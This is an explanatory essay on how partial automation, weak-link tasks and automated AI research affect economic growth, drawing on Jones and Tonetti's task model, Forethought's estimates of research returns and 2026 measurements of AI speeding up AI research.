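Machines will probably be able to do some kinds of work long before others, so production may still need people for a long time. During that time, human labour limits output much as scarce land or energy would in a fully automated economy. This limit can loosen, however, because machines may later take over tasks that only people can do today.

### Output as a chain of tasks

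Economists usually study partial automation with a task model. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, divide production into a fixed range of tasks, which in farming might include tilling soil and planting seed. Machines and people are perfect substitutes within a task, so firms use whichever is cheaper. Across tasks, the elasticity of substitution is below one, so a farmer who tills ten times as much land but plants no more seed gets little extra harvest.

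Jones and Tonetti use the term "weak link" for a task that holds back the rest. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), a set of slides that draws on the same model, gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which was destroyed by a single faulty seal.

Suppose people and machines each do half of the tasks, and the elasticity is 0.5. Output is then

Y = 1/(0.5/m + 0.5/h)

where m is the quantity of each automated task and h the quantity of each human one. If both are 2, output is 2. Machines that are ten times better raise output only to about 3.6, and no improvement in them can raise it above 4.

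If machines instead take over half of the remaining tasks, the same people can concentrate on a quarter of all tasks. Each of those tasks gets twice as much labour as before, and the ceiling on output rises from 4 to 16.

Erdil and Besiroglu give a general formula for this ceiling. If output is 1 when people do everything, and machines then supply all but a share f of the tasks in unlimited quantities, output rises to

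f^((1−ρ)/ρ)

The parameter ρ is negative, and tasks complement one another more strongly as it falls. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1/(1 − ρ). If people still do a tenth of the tasks, output rises 100-fold when ρ is −1 and about 32-fold when ρ is −2.

| Share of tasks people still do | Elasticity near 0 | Elasticity 0.33 (ρ = −2) | Elasticity 0.5 (ρ = −1) | Elasticity 0.8 (ρ = −0.25) |
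|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2-fold | 2.8-fold | 4-fold | 32-fold |
| 25% | 4-fold | 8-fold | 16-fold | 1,000-fold |
| 10% | 10-fold | 32-fold | 100-fold | 100,000-fold |
| 1% | 100-fold | 1,000-fold | 10,000-fold | 10-billion-fold |

These figures combine two effects. If ρ is −1 and machines take over 90% of the tasks, output rises tenfold even if nobody changes jobs, because those tasks no longer limit output. If the workers who used to do them then move to the remaining tasks, those tasks get ten times as much labour, and output rises tenfold again.

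Some much smaller estimates leave out the second effect. Jones and Tonetti calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at half of all human work, roughly the part that someone could do remotely with a computer. With an elasticity of 0.3, output rises by less than 20%. This calculation assumes that the displaced workers do not move to other tasks. If they moved and did the remaining human work as well as the people already doing it, output would rise by about 48%. If the capital stock then grew in proportion to output, output would settle at about 2.7 times its original level. The estimate of less than 20% is a better guide to the first few years, since an office worker needs time to retrain as an electrician.

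### When a one-time gain counts as explosive

A 100-fold rise in output is enormous, but it happens only once. It counts as explosive growth throughout only if it takes less than 18 years. A 32-fold rise would have to happen within about 13 years. Over 50 years, growth would average about 10% a year for the 100-fold rise and 7% for the 32-fold rise. Afterwards, growth would fall to the rate at which people get better at the tasks they still do, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year.

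The gain continues only if the human share of tasks keeps shrinking. With an elasticity of 0.5, each halving of the share quadruples output, whether it falls from 50% to 25% or from 2% to 1%. More generally, if the share shrinks at rate x and machines are plentiful, output grows at rate

x/(1 − σ)

where σ is the elasticity between tasks. Growth of 30% a year then requires x to be about 13% if σ is 0.5, and about 18% if it is 0.3. The human share would have to halve every four or five years. By Jones and Tonetti's estimates, it halved about every 40 years in American business between 1950 and 2023.

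This formula also shows why wider automation looks like labour-augmenting technology in economic data. When machines take over some tasks, the same people have more time for each remaining task, which has the same effect as hiring more people. Capital is spread over more tasks, so each gets less of it. Aghion and colleagues therefore describe automation as labour-augmenting and capital-depleting.

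The data fit this description. In American private business, labour-augmenting technology improved by 2.3% a year between 1950 and 2023, while capital-augmenting technology declined by 1.0% a year. A more plausible explanation for the decline is that firms spread machines over more and more tasks than that the machines themselves got worse. So the labour-augmenting progress that made steady growth possible may have come largely from better machines. That progress would end with full automation, because there would be no human tasks left on which to concentrate labour.

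### What automation has contributed since 1950

Jones and Tonetti use the task model to estimate how much of past growth came from automation. They start from growth in total factor productivity, the usual measure of technological progress. This is the part of output growth that increases in capital and labour cannot account for, and it was 1.2% a year in American private business over the period.

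Automating a task adds nothing to this figure at first, because firms switch when a machine becomes as cheap as a worker. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps getting better or cheaper while the worker mostly does not. Jones and Tonetti suggest that a college graduate without a computer is probably not much better at writing essays or inverting matrices today than in 1950.

The automation estimates come from a ChatGPT research tool, which was asked to list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far machines had taken over each one, decade by decade. The automated share of tasks across private business rose from about 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, which means machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

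With an elasticity of 0.3, an automation rate of 1.7% accounts for labour-augmenting progress of about 2.4% a year, slightly more than the 2.3% in the data. People getting better at their tasks and all other sources of productivity must then together contribute about −0.1% a year. This implies that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. In the computer industry, the gap was at least 9.5 points.

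Jones and Tonetti also calculate what would have happened if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. At least 87% of the productivity growth since then would not have happened. Capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero instead of rising to 42%, because ever better machines would have been working on tasks that were no longer scarce.

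There is reasonable evidence for the low elasticity. Studies of capital and labour as a whole find values of roughly 0.3 to 0.7, and the elasticity between tasks should be lower because these estimates also include the effect of firms switching tasks from people to machines. The share of American business income that goes to the owners of computing equipment fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, although computing power grew enormously. That share should have risen if computing could easily replace other inputs, so its fall also suggests a low elasticity.

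The automation rate is much less certain. If the true rate were half of ChatGPT's estimate, the gap between machines and people would shrink from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the main historical finding would largely disappear. In the January version of the paper, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the "weak link" in their results. Their estimates are also still changing. The January version put the gap at five points or more, and the March version put it at three or more.

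They also assume that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first. They justify this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines tend to do well at tasks people find hard, such as chess, and badly at tasks people do without effort, such as walking.

### Simulations to 2040 and beyond

To model the future, Jones and Tonetti add research. Researchers use a fixed share of output, and producing that share takes the same mix of tasks as producing everything else, so automating production also automates research. New ideas improve machines much more than people. As machines improve, they become cheaper than people at more tasks, so the feedback loop between output and research also speeds up automation.

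Ideas get harder to find at the usual rate, with λ = 1 and β = 3 in the notation of the earlier section on automated research, so the returns to research, r, are one third. People save 20% of output. Each year, 5% of capital wears out and the population grows by 1%.

The simulations differ in how fast machines improve. In the first, which treats AI as a continuation of past automation, machines keep the 3.6-point lead measured in private business. Growth in output per person starts at 2% a year and reaches only 2.5% by 2075. In 2060, people are 13% richer than they would be if growth stayed at 2%.

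Jones and Tonetti run this simulation with three assumptions about the very long run. If people always have to do 3% of the tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year. If machines can do every task by some finite date, growth explodes. If the human share keeps shrinking towards zero without reaching it, growth approaches 19% a year. The three paths are almost identical for the first 75 years, so nobody could tell from economic data in those decades which future to expect.

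The other simulation assumes that machines throughout the economy have the 9.5-point lead measured in the computer industry. Growth is 4.2% at the start, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Output becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Actual growth in output per person is about 2%, so the simulation doesn't match the real economy even at the start.

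Jones's slides from May 2026 update the figures for the fast case, now called "Moore's Law everywhere" after the long-running exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip. Growth in this case rises from 4.7% to 7.3% and then to 13.0% at successive dates. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post that criticizes the model, dates the last figure to 2040. If that date is right, even the fast case would be less than halfway to explosive growth in 2040, although growth would be accelerating quickly.

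The condition for growth to accelerate without limit, with the human share shrinking towards zero, is

r × (θ_L + θ_K × s/(1 − s)) > 1

Here s is capital's long-run share of income, and θ_K and θ_L are the percentages by which machines and people become more productive when the stock of ideas rises by 1%. If both θ_K and θ_L were 1, the condition would reduce to r + s > 1, which is the earlier condition r + α > 1 with capital's share in place of the capital exponent. With r at one third and s at 36%, the sum would be only 0.69.

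In the calibrated model, however, ideas help machines far more than they help people. The first simulation sets θ_K at 4.13 and θ_L at 0.5, making the left-hand side about 0.95. In the second, θ_K is 9.96 and the left-hand side is about 2.06.

A value of 0.95 is too close to 1 to tell which side of the threshold the economy is on. By an approximate formula in the paper, an automation rate of 1.8% instead of 1.7% would be enough to cross it. As with the earlier threshold, crossing it would hardly affect growth for decades. The long-run growth rate of 19% also depends on the population growing by 1% a year forever. If the population stopped growing, economic growth would eventually fade.

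In an essay with the same title as his slides, Jones argues that AI could well speed up growth, but that the large gains will not come until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. His slides use self-driving cars as an example of the delay, since a well-known American race for driverless vehicles took place more than twenty years ago, in 2005. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) finds the case for a slow start convincing.

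### Whether the model automates too slowly

Critics of the simulations mostly accept the mathematics but question whether the past is a good guide to the pace of automation. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quotes the January version, in which output in 2040 is only 4% higher than with constant growth. He considers the paper a very reasonable account of past growth but doubts it will change the minds of people who expect AI to transform the economy. Its parameters come from four decades or more of data, but the important new information about AI has arrived in the last three to five years.

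One of the changes Coey suggests to the model is to let inventors aim at the bottlenecks, where they would earn the most, as they can in reality. In the current version, each new idea improves machines at every task. This objection has some force and fits Acemoglu's argument that profit leads inventors to work on the scarcer input. But inventors had the same incentive before 2023, so the measured automation rate already includes their response to it. The model would be too slow only if AI makes it easier to target and remove bottlenecks.

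Another suggestion is to let machines help people with bottleneck tasks without replacing them. In the simulations, people improve at their own tasks by 0.5% a year, and this becomes the economy's growth rate if some tasks always need people. If AI tools could raise that rate of improvement to 5%, long-run growth would also be 5%, even with no further automation. Coey also proposes a separate stock of digital workers that investors can expand, and research parameters that change as AI helps scientists search earlier work and choose better experiments. He acknowledges that proposing extensions is much easier than building a model with them.

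Bayesian Investor argues in a blog post that the model automates too slowly. He expects robots to match people at general physical work by about 2030, whereas he reads Jones's calibration as putting that in the 2040s or later. He thinks this difference explains nearly all of their disagreement about growth, and he expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. He thinks some weak links would remain, but mostly in things like energy rather than human labour.

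He is right that the elasticity between human and automated tasks stops mattering once no essential task needs people. His evidence for when that will happen is weaker. It relies mainly on the rapid increase in the length of computer tasks that AI systems can complete, and on the claim that the same pattern extends to physical work. Jones and Tonetti's data can't be used to settle this either, because their series end between 2017 and 2023. The automation rate for private business has been fairly stable since 1950 and slowed slightly after 2000, despite the internet, but it has risen substantially in the software industry.

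The speed of automation can outweigh the effect of weak links. Jones also co-wrote *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. The paper uses a similar task model with an elasticity of 0.5, but it assumes the pace of AI instead of deriving it from history.

| Scenario | Extra output in 2030, compared with no AI |
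|---|---|
| Modest change | 1.6% |
| Substantial change | 8.3% |
| Extreme change | 32% |

In the extreme scenario, by 2030 AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and output grows by 15% a year. That is half the threshold for explosive growth, reached without robots and with very little contribution from faster research. Korinek and colleagues do not assign probabilities to the scenarios. Their model also stops at 2030 and leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation, so it cannot show whether such growth would last. Davidson and colleagues model that feedback and also find that bottlenecks do not prevent accelerating growth if tasks are automated fast enough.

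The dispute is mostly about x, the rate at which machines take over human tasks. With an elasticity of 0.3, x has to be roughly ten times its historical value for wider automation alone to produce explosive growth. The case for such a jump depends on AI being general enough to take over many different tasks at once. Past automation provides little evidence about this because it mostly proceeded one task at a time.

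### Automation that depends on data, machines and computing

*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models the pace of automation as dependent on data, rather than extrapolating x from the past. Firms generate data whenever they carry out a task. A law firm produces contracts, for example, and a delivery company produces records of its routes. These data make machines more productive, so firms use machines for more tasks.

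With a fixed capital stock, this process can automate nearly everything, but it slows down. The share of tasks that people do, x, follows a power law, so it falls by the same proportion each time the elapsed time doubles. If x were inversely proportional to time, it would be 10% after ten years, 2% after fifty and 1% after a hundred. People would keep a small share of tasks for a long time because their labour remained cheaper there, even though machines could do the work.

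If people can also invest in more capital, Farboodi and colleagues prove that output becomes infinite in finite time. This holds even if tasks are strong complements, extra data bring steeply diminishing returns and machines wear out quickly. Data improve machines at the tasks they already do and make new tasks worth automating. Since data do not wear out, these improvements accumulate. Technology in the model improves without a separate research sector, as in Hanson's version with learning by doing.

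Automation can also proceed unevenly in the model. Data from one task may help with another, so automation can spread from task to task. If a chain of such links connects every pair of tasks, machines eventually take over almost all of them. But if the links are strong within a few industries and weak outside them, those industries may automate quickly while people still do most of the work elsewhere. Wages rise at first, then stagnate once the economy approaches full automation.

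The range of tasks machines can do may also grow faster than factories can build the machines to do them. In 2024, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh analysed this as a race between automation and capital accumulation. The formula f^((1−ρ)/ρ) leaves out this possible shortage because it assumes an unlimited supply of machine work.

Suppose the elasticity is 0.5, machines do twice as much work in total as people, and they are as good as people at any task they can do. If they can do half of the tasks, output is 2.7 times what people would produce alone, and the wage is 1.8 times as high as it would be without machines. Now suppose machines become able to do 90% of tasks, but nobody builds more machines. There are only enough machines for two thirds of the tasks, so output rises only to 3 times what people would produce alone. The wage falls back to its level without machines, because machines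 and people now compete for the same tasks.

If investment later raises the supply of machine work to 20 times that of people, output rises to about 20 and the wage to about 3.9. Reaching 90 times the original output, close to the ceiling of 100, would take about 730 times as much machine work as human work. After a sudden improvement in what AI can do, the speed of growth would therefore depend on how quickly the economy can build machines or make them more productive.

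Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) combines these elements. The share of tasks that machines can do depends on how much computation goes into AI, adjusted for improvements in software. Investors choose how much to spend on chips and other capital, rapid investment costs more, and research follows a semi-endogenous growth model. The model therefore derives the pace of automation from investment instead of assuming it. The main uncertainty is how much computation full automation would require, which we can't measure from any existing economy.

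### New tasks for people

The discussion so far has treated the list of tasks as fixed, but economic progress also creates new kinds of work, such as computer repair. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, attribute past wage growth and labour's stable share of income to the creation of new tasks. Some technologies took tasks away from people, while others created tasks in which people had an advantage over machines. On this view, the future of work depends on the balance between these two kinds of technology.

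New tasks could also affect the estimates of past automation. For the car industry, for instance, Jones and Tonetti told ChatGPT to list only tasks that firms already did in 1950. If many human tasks have appeared since then, people's share of all tasks has fallen more slowly than estimated.

Jones and Tonetti justify the fixed list by treating most new tasks as new ways to do old ones. A farmer still tills the soil, but with a satellite-guided tractor instead of an ox. They also point out that if tasks are complements, adding an essential task can reduce output because it adds another weak link. New tasks that create new products would be different, because people can buy more of one product and less of another. They tried a version of the model along these lines and report many of the same predictions.

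The argument from new tasks is much weaker if machines can match every human ability. A firm that invents a new task would then have no more reason to give it to a person than to a machine. People kept finding new work in the past because each generation of machines could do only certain things. A machine able to learn any job could also learn the new ones, and might do so sooner than people do.

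The exception is work that customers value because a person does it. Jones mentions the arts, music and sport. Even if a robot could outrun every sprinter, people might still prefer to watch the Olympic final. If such work complements everything else people buy, they will spend a growing share of their income on it as other goods become cheap, and its slow improvement will hold back the growth of total output. Fans could still switch to cheaper entertainment, so whether this happens depends on their tastes as much as on what machines can do.

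## Automated research when production still needs people

AI systems may learn to do research long before they can do everything else, because much research takes place on computers while much production involves physical work. AI would then improve technology without human researchers, but producing goods and services would still require human labour. Growth could still accelerate, but only if the returns to research are much higher than the usual estimate for the economy as a whole.

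### Why the returns to research must exceed 1

When people do the production, output is

Y = A · L

where L is the number of workers and A is labour-augmenting technology. The formula leaves out equipment because its stock grows in step with effective labour, as it did before automation.

The research equation is the same as with automated production. While people also do the research, research effort (R) is the number of researchers. In the long run, technology grows r times as fast as research effort. If research effort grows at the same rate as the population, n, output per person grows at r × n. With r at one third and population growth of 1% a year, that is 0.33% a year. Actual growth has been much faster because a rising share of people have gone into research, which cannot continue forever.

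If machines do the research, R is whatever a fixed share of output can buy. It grows as fast as total output, which is the growth rate of output per person, g, plus n. Therefore

g = r(g + n), or g = rn/(1 − r)

With r at one third, fully automating research raises long-run growth, g, from a third of population growth to half of it, or from 0.33% to 0.5% a year in the example. If the population is constant, growth fades to zero whether or not research is automated.

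For growth to accelerate, each improvement must pay for a faster one. A 1% improvement in technology raises output by 1%, and research spending with it. The extra research speeds up progress by λ%, while the growing difficulty of ideas slows it by β%. Growth therefore accelerates if λ is greater than β, or

r > 1

This is stricter than the condition with automated production, because extra output cannot pay for more human workers as it could for more machines.

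Ordinary equipment lowers the threshold for explosive growth somewhat. If A multiplies the output of equipment as well as labour, as in the earlier model, and equipment has an exponent of one third, the condition r + α > 1 becomes r > 2/3. The economy-wide estimate of r, about one third, is below both thresholds, as is Ekerdt and Wu's higher figure of 0.6.

Even so, automating research could cause a large temporary surge in growth. Suppose output grows by 2% a year and automation suddenly multiplies research effort by ten, so growth jumps to 20%. The table shows what happens next if the population is constant and λ is 1.

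| Returns to research (r) | Growth after 10 years | Growth after 20 years | Output after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 4% | 2.2% | 3-fold |
| 0.8 | 13% | 10% | 16-fold |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 55-fold |
| 1.5 | 60% | no finite value | infinite after 15 years |

With r at one third, growth returns to 2% after about 22 years. By then, output has roughly tripled and is about twice what it would have been with steady 2% growth.

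### Returns to research in chips and software

The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. Such a machine would not cause one if r is below 1. But the economy-wide estimate of r averages over activities such as haircuts and housebuilding, where productivity has barely improved. AI research depends heavily on chips and software, which have progressed much faster.

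Progress in these fields also increases research effort directly. If new software needs half as much computing power, the same data centre can run twice as many AI researchers. The condition above then applies with software in place of A and a fixed stock of chips in place of L. If r for software is greater than 1, AI software can keep improving faster and faster without new chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which Tom Davidson co-wrote, examines whether r is greater than 1.

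The simplest way to estimate r is to count how many times a technology's performance has doubled for each doubling of the total research into it. For chips, performance means computing power per dollar, which according to Forethought has doubled about seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending. For graphics processors, the type of chip used for AI, the figure was about five between 2006 and 2022. Both estimates may be somewhat too high.

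For software, performance usually means how little computing power a program needs to reach a given result. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, compared such performance gains with research effort in five areas. Their best data were for computer chess, where they used the history of the program Stockfish.

| Field | Estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Whole economy | 0.3 | |
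| Computer chess | 0.8 | |
| Linear programming (planning problems, such as routing) | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Satisfiability solvers (checking whether logical conditions conflict) | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Graphics processors | 5 | |

Most of the central estimates for software are above 1, but three of the four ranges include values below 1. Also, the estimate for vision is about the computing power needed to train a system, while the number of AI researchers depends on the computing power needed to run one.

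Forethought nevertheless took 1 to 4 as a first estimate of r for AI software. It reasoned that training improvements combine with other gains, such as better prompting, and that new capabilities matter as well as efficiency. Each consideration could raise r by up to a factor of two, but both factors are judgements rather than measurements.

The larger problem is that dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of the number of researchers attributes all the progress to researchers. Suppose efficiency triples every year while the number of researchers doubles. The ratio, r, is then about 1.6. Now suppose computing power for experiments also tripled every year and mattered as much as the researchers did. Total research effort then grew faster than the number of researchers, so r falls to about 1.2. If the stock of chips stops growing, only the researchers' half of the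 effort can still increase, so the number to compare with 1 is about 0.6. The same growth in efficiency and researchers can therefore imply either accelerating or fading progress, depending on how much the experiments contributed.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho warn that simple division probably overstates the returns substantially in computer chess, and that even their better methods give only weak evidence that research causes progress there. Forethought lowered its estimate for AI software to between 0.5 and 2 after allowing for a fixed amount of computing power. That range runs from about half the threshold to about twice it.

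Ideas from other fields cause a similar error. Chip designers benefit from better lasers, purer chemicals and faster design software, most of which their own research budgets did not pay for. If only chip research were automated, these contributions would not speed up with it, and an r of 5 would be too high. They would speed up if machines also took over research in the other fields. A model of automated research therefore needs to include the links between fields.

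Progress could still be rapid for a time if r were slightly below 1. Forethought calculates that if AI software doubles in the first month after full automation and r is 0.7, the next four doublings would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would improve about 30-fold in just under a year before slowing further. If r were 3, those four doublings would take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days.

### Research fields that feed one another

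In their NBER working paper, Davidson and colleagues model research as a network of sectors in which progress in one makes research in others more productive. In this technological feedback loop, better chips can run more AI researchers, who improve software, which makes each chip more useful for designing the next one. In a second, economic loop, better technology raises output, and higher output pays for more research.

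Growth accelerates if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a test for this. It uses a matrix that shows, for each pair of inputs, how much a 1% increase in the first would speed up additions to the second. Growth accelerates if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all the loops, is greater than 1.

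A small example gives a simpler version of the condition. Suppose the number of AI researchers is proportional to software efficiency, multiplied by computing power per dollar, multiplied by spending on chips. Spending on chips is a fixed share of output, which depends on general technology because people still do the production. If machines do a share f of the research in a field, 1% more AI researchers eventually improve that field's technology by f × r percent. The improvements in the three fields multiply one another, so their percentages add up, and growth accelerates if

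f₁r₁ + f₂r₂ + f₃r₃ > 1

where the three terms are for software, chips and general technology. The table gives this sum when software research is fully automated, using an r of 5 for chips and one third for general technology.

| r for software | No automation elsewhere | 5% elsewhere | 20% elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 1.57 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.82 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.27 | 2.07 |
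| 2 | 2.00 | 2.27 | 3.07 |

Automating 5% of the other research lowers the r that software needs from 1 to about 0.73. Almost all of this reduction comes from chips, where returns are so high that automating a fifth of the research would be enough by itself. Fully automating general research would provide only a third of what is needed. If the true r for chips is 2.5 instead of 5, the r that software needs falls only to about 0.86.

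Davidson and colleagues simulate a similar case, calibrated to trends in AI progress. In their simulation, full automation of software research, together with 5% automation in other sectors, leads to a singularity within six years. The model in the earlier section took 41 years to reach infinite output, but its economy started out growing 10% a year. Forethought estimates that the efficiency of AI software doubles about every six months, which is continuous growth of nearly 140% a year. If we treat the whole network as one field that starts at this rate, with an r of 1.27, the formula for T gives 3.4 years when λ is 1 and 6.8 years when λ is 0.5. So a singularity within about six years requires only a modest margin above the threshold.

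The result changes if people remain essential to some research tasks. The small example assumes an elasticity of one between human and machine research. With a lower elasticity, the human tasks would become weak links unless machines took them over quickly enough.

Accelerating AI progress may also take a long time to noticeably affect output. Near the threshold in the small example, with 5% automation outside software, general technology improves only about a sixtieth as fast as the number of AI researchers grows. If that number doubled every month, output would grow by about 14% a year, less than half the rate that counts as explosive growth.

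That limits the economic loop too. AI companies can increase their spending much faster than the economy grows, but not for long. An industry that started by spending 1% of world output and doubled its spending every year would need all of it within seven years. After that, spending on chips could grow only as fast as output, and output would still depend on people.

An earlier essay by Forethought puts the odds that each loop could sustain accelerating AI progress by itself at roughly 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These figures are the authors' judgements, and the essay refers to forthcoming mathematical work by Halperin and Houlden, two of Davidson's co-authors on the NBER paper. The chip production loop requires machines that can build chip factories, so it would not operate fully while production still needs people.

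### Computing power and experiments

AI research takes computing power as well as thinking. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for final training runs and most of the rest for experiments. Automated researchers would produce far more ideas, but a company with a fixed stock of chips could not test them all.

How much this matters again depends on the elasticity of substitution, here between thinking and experiments. If the two have equal weight and an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited thinking can at most double research effort. If the elasticity is above 1, there is no ceiling.

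Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how the companies' use of researchers and computing power varied with their relative prices. In their basic model, the two are substitutes. In a second version, which accounts for full-scale experiments becoming more expensive as the leading AI models get larger, they are complements. Because the results conflict and the data cover only four companies, it remains unclear whether researchers and computing power are substitutes or complements.

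Forethought gives several reasons why a fixed stock of chips might not stop progress. More efficient algorithms let the same chips run more experiments. Researchers can also learn a lot from small experiments. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that had used less than a thousandth of the computing power. Automated researchers could also plan experiments more carefully, stop unpromising ones early, and concentrate on methods such as prompting that need little computing power.

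These workarounds are plausible, but past progress may have depended on growing computing power in a way they would not replace. Researchers kept gaining access to larger models, and each new size may have offered easy improvements that nobody had looked for before. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates by Hans Gundlach and co-authors that algorithms for the main phase of training improved by 2.5 times a year for the largest models but by only 1.5 times for small ones. In an extreme version of this idea, a model's capability is

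C = min(A, T) · T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. If T stays at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it further achieves nothing until T increases.

Training a leading model takes chips and time, possibly several months. Forethought replies that a company could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next training run. For instance, a 30-fold gain could make training three times as fast and leave a tenfold gain for making the model larger. If this works, long training runs would delay the acceleration but not prevent it.

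More efficient AI researchers would not help with tasks that only people can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore separates two effects of better AI technology. In the model, a 1% improvement in the technology increases the amount of AI research per chip by η% and reduces the share of research tasks that only people can do by μ%. The model assumes that tasks are complements and leaves out experiments and training.

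According to the formula for automation in the previous section, if the elasticity between tasks is 0.5 and machines are plentiful, a 1% fall in the human-only share raises research effort by 2%. With r at 1, μ must therefore be at least 0.5 to keep progress from slowing, however large η is. The software estimates above mostly measure efficiency, so they provide little evidence on whether this condition holds.

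Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies could measure the role of computing power directly by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and chips. They acknowledge this would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

### Data and useful capabilities

AI systems also need data, and some of the most useful data may come only from real economic activity. A system cannot work out by reasoning alone how a hospital schedules its operations or why a factory's customers return its products. In the model by Farboodi and colleagues, firms generate data by carrying out tasks, so the supply of data grows with production. If production still needs people, this supply may grow slowly even when research is fully automated.

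The evidence on whether data will run short is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most apparent algorithmic progress is really progress in data. They also cite a 2024 analysis by Anson Ho and co-authors, who found that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data, which would make a shortage less likely. Some improvements in data, such as removing low-quality text, may be possible only once, but others could continue because AI systems can help design practice tasks for future models.

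Practice tasks work best when a computer can check the answer, as in programming, mathematics and games. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which raise economic output. The feedback loop requires only narrow capabilities, so AI systems could keep improving at AI research while remaining mediocre at nursing or managing a building site. In that case, AI technology would accelerate but output would not.

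The acceleration in AI research might also be brief. Suppose training a model takes two steps of 50 hours each, and AI can speed up only one of them. Even if that step becomes instantaneous, training still takes 50 hours. Some steps also have a natural limit. If a program already uses half of a chip's maximum speed, it can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues think AI will very probably be better at some parts of model training than at others, and that such "growth spurts" are likely as a result.

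### Measurements from 2026

Cunningham and colleagues also make a first attempt to estimate whether the feedback loop in AI research is already strong enough to sustain an acceleration. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. In past data, doubling training compute has added about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling the efficiency of algorithms has the same effect.

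They take r to be 1 because estimates suggest that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. With that value, research effort must double each time efficiency doubles. A doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points, so each point must raise research effort by about 15%.

For comparison, Anthropic's staff estimated in 2026 that the company's AI model, Claude, made them about four times as productive. Claude had gained about 16 points since February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. At that rate, research effort rises by only about 50% each time efficiency doubles.

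The fourfold figure is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. They add that faster engineers do not speed up research by the same factor, because research needs other inputs. The loop is therefore probably weaker than 9% implies. However, 9% is an average over more than a year, and they believe the effect of each additional point is increasing. They conclude that the loop does not yet sustain an acceleration but seems to be getting stronger.

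This conclusion depends a lot on how quickly algorithms improve. The paper lists several estimates, and the table shows what each would imply if research effort triples every year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Implied r | Extra research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (main phase of training, largest models) | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold (the paper's choice) | 1.0 | 15% |
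| 3.5-fold (all improvements) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold (all improvements, a 2026 estimate) | 2.1 | 7% |

With the last estimate, 9% per point would be enough. If AI had only doubled productivity, the figure would be about 4% per point, which is too low in every row. Doubling is the upper end of what technical workers reported in a 2026 survey by the research organisation METR. Research effort may also have grown more than threefold recently, which would lower r. The loop therefore still seems too weak on the available data, but not by a wide margin.

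METR (2026), where two of the paper's authors work, calls the calibration "very loose" in a note on the paper. The two do not find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

AI companies have published other signs that AI is changing their research. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's engineers add about eight times as many lines of code each day as they did in 2024. It also compares Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. The best model did better than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models from 2025.

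OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding assistants had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August.

All of these figures are self-reported, and most measure activity rather than progress. More code may not mean better models, and higher spending shows that researchers find the agents useful but not how much faster they make discoveries. Anthropic's own assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, in the model's September 2026 system card, is closer to a measure of results. It finds no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI.

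Outside the companies, METR has tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 successive improvements made training 33 times as fast. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each further 1% gain, though it considers the estimate very uncertain. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on the record from March 2026, and found that agents had so far made only small contributions.

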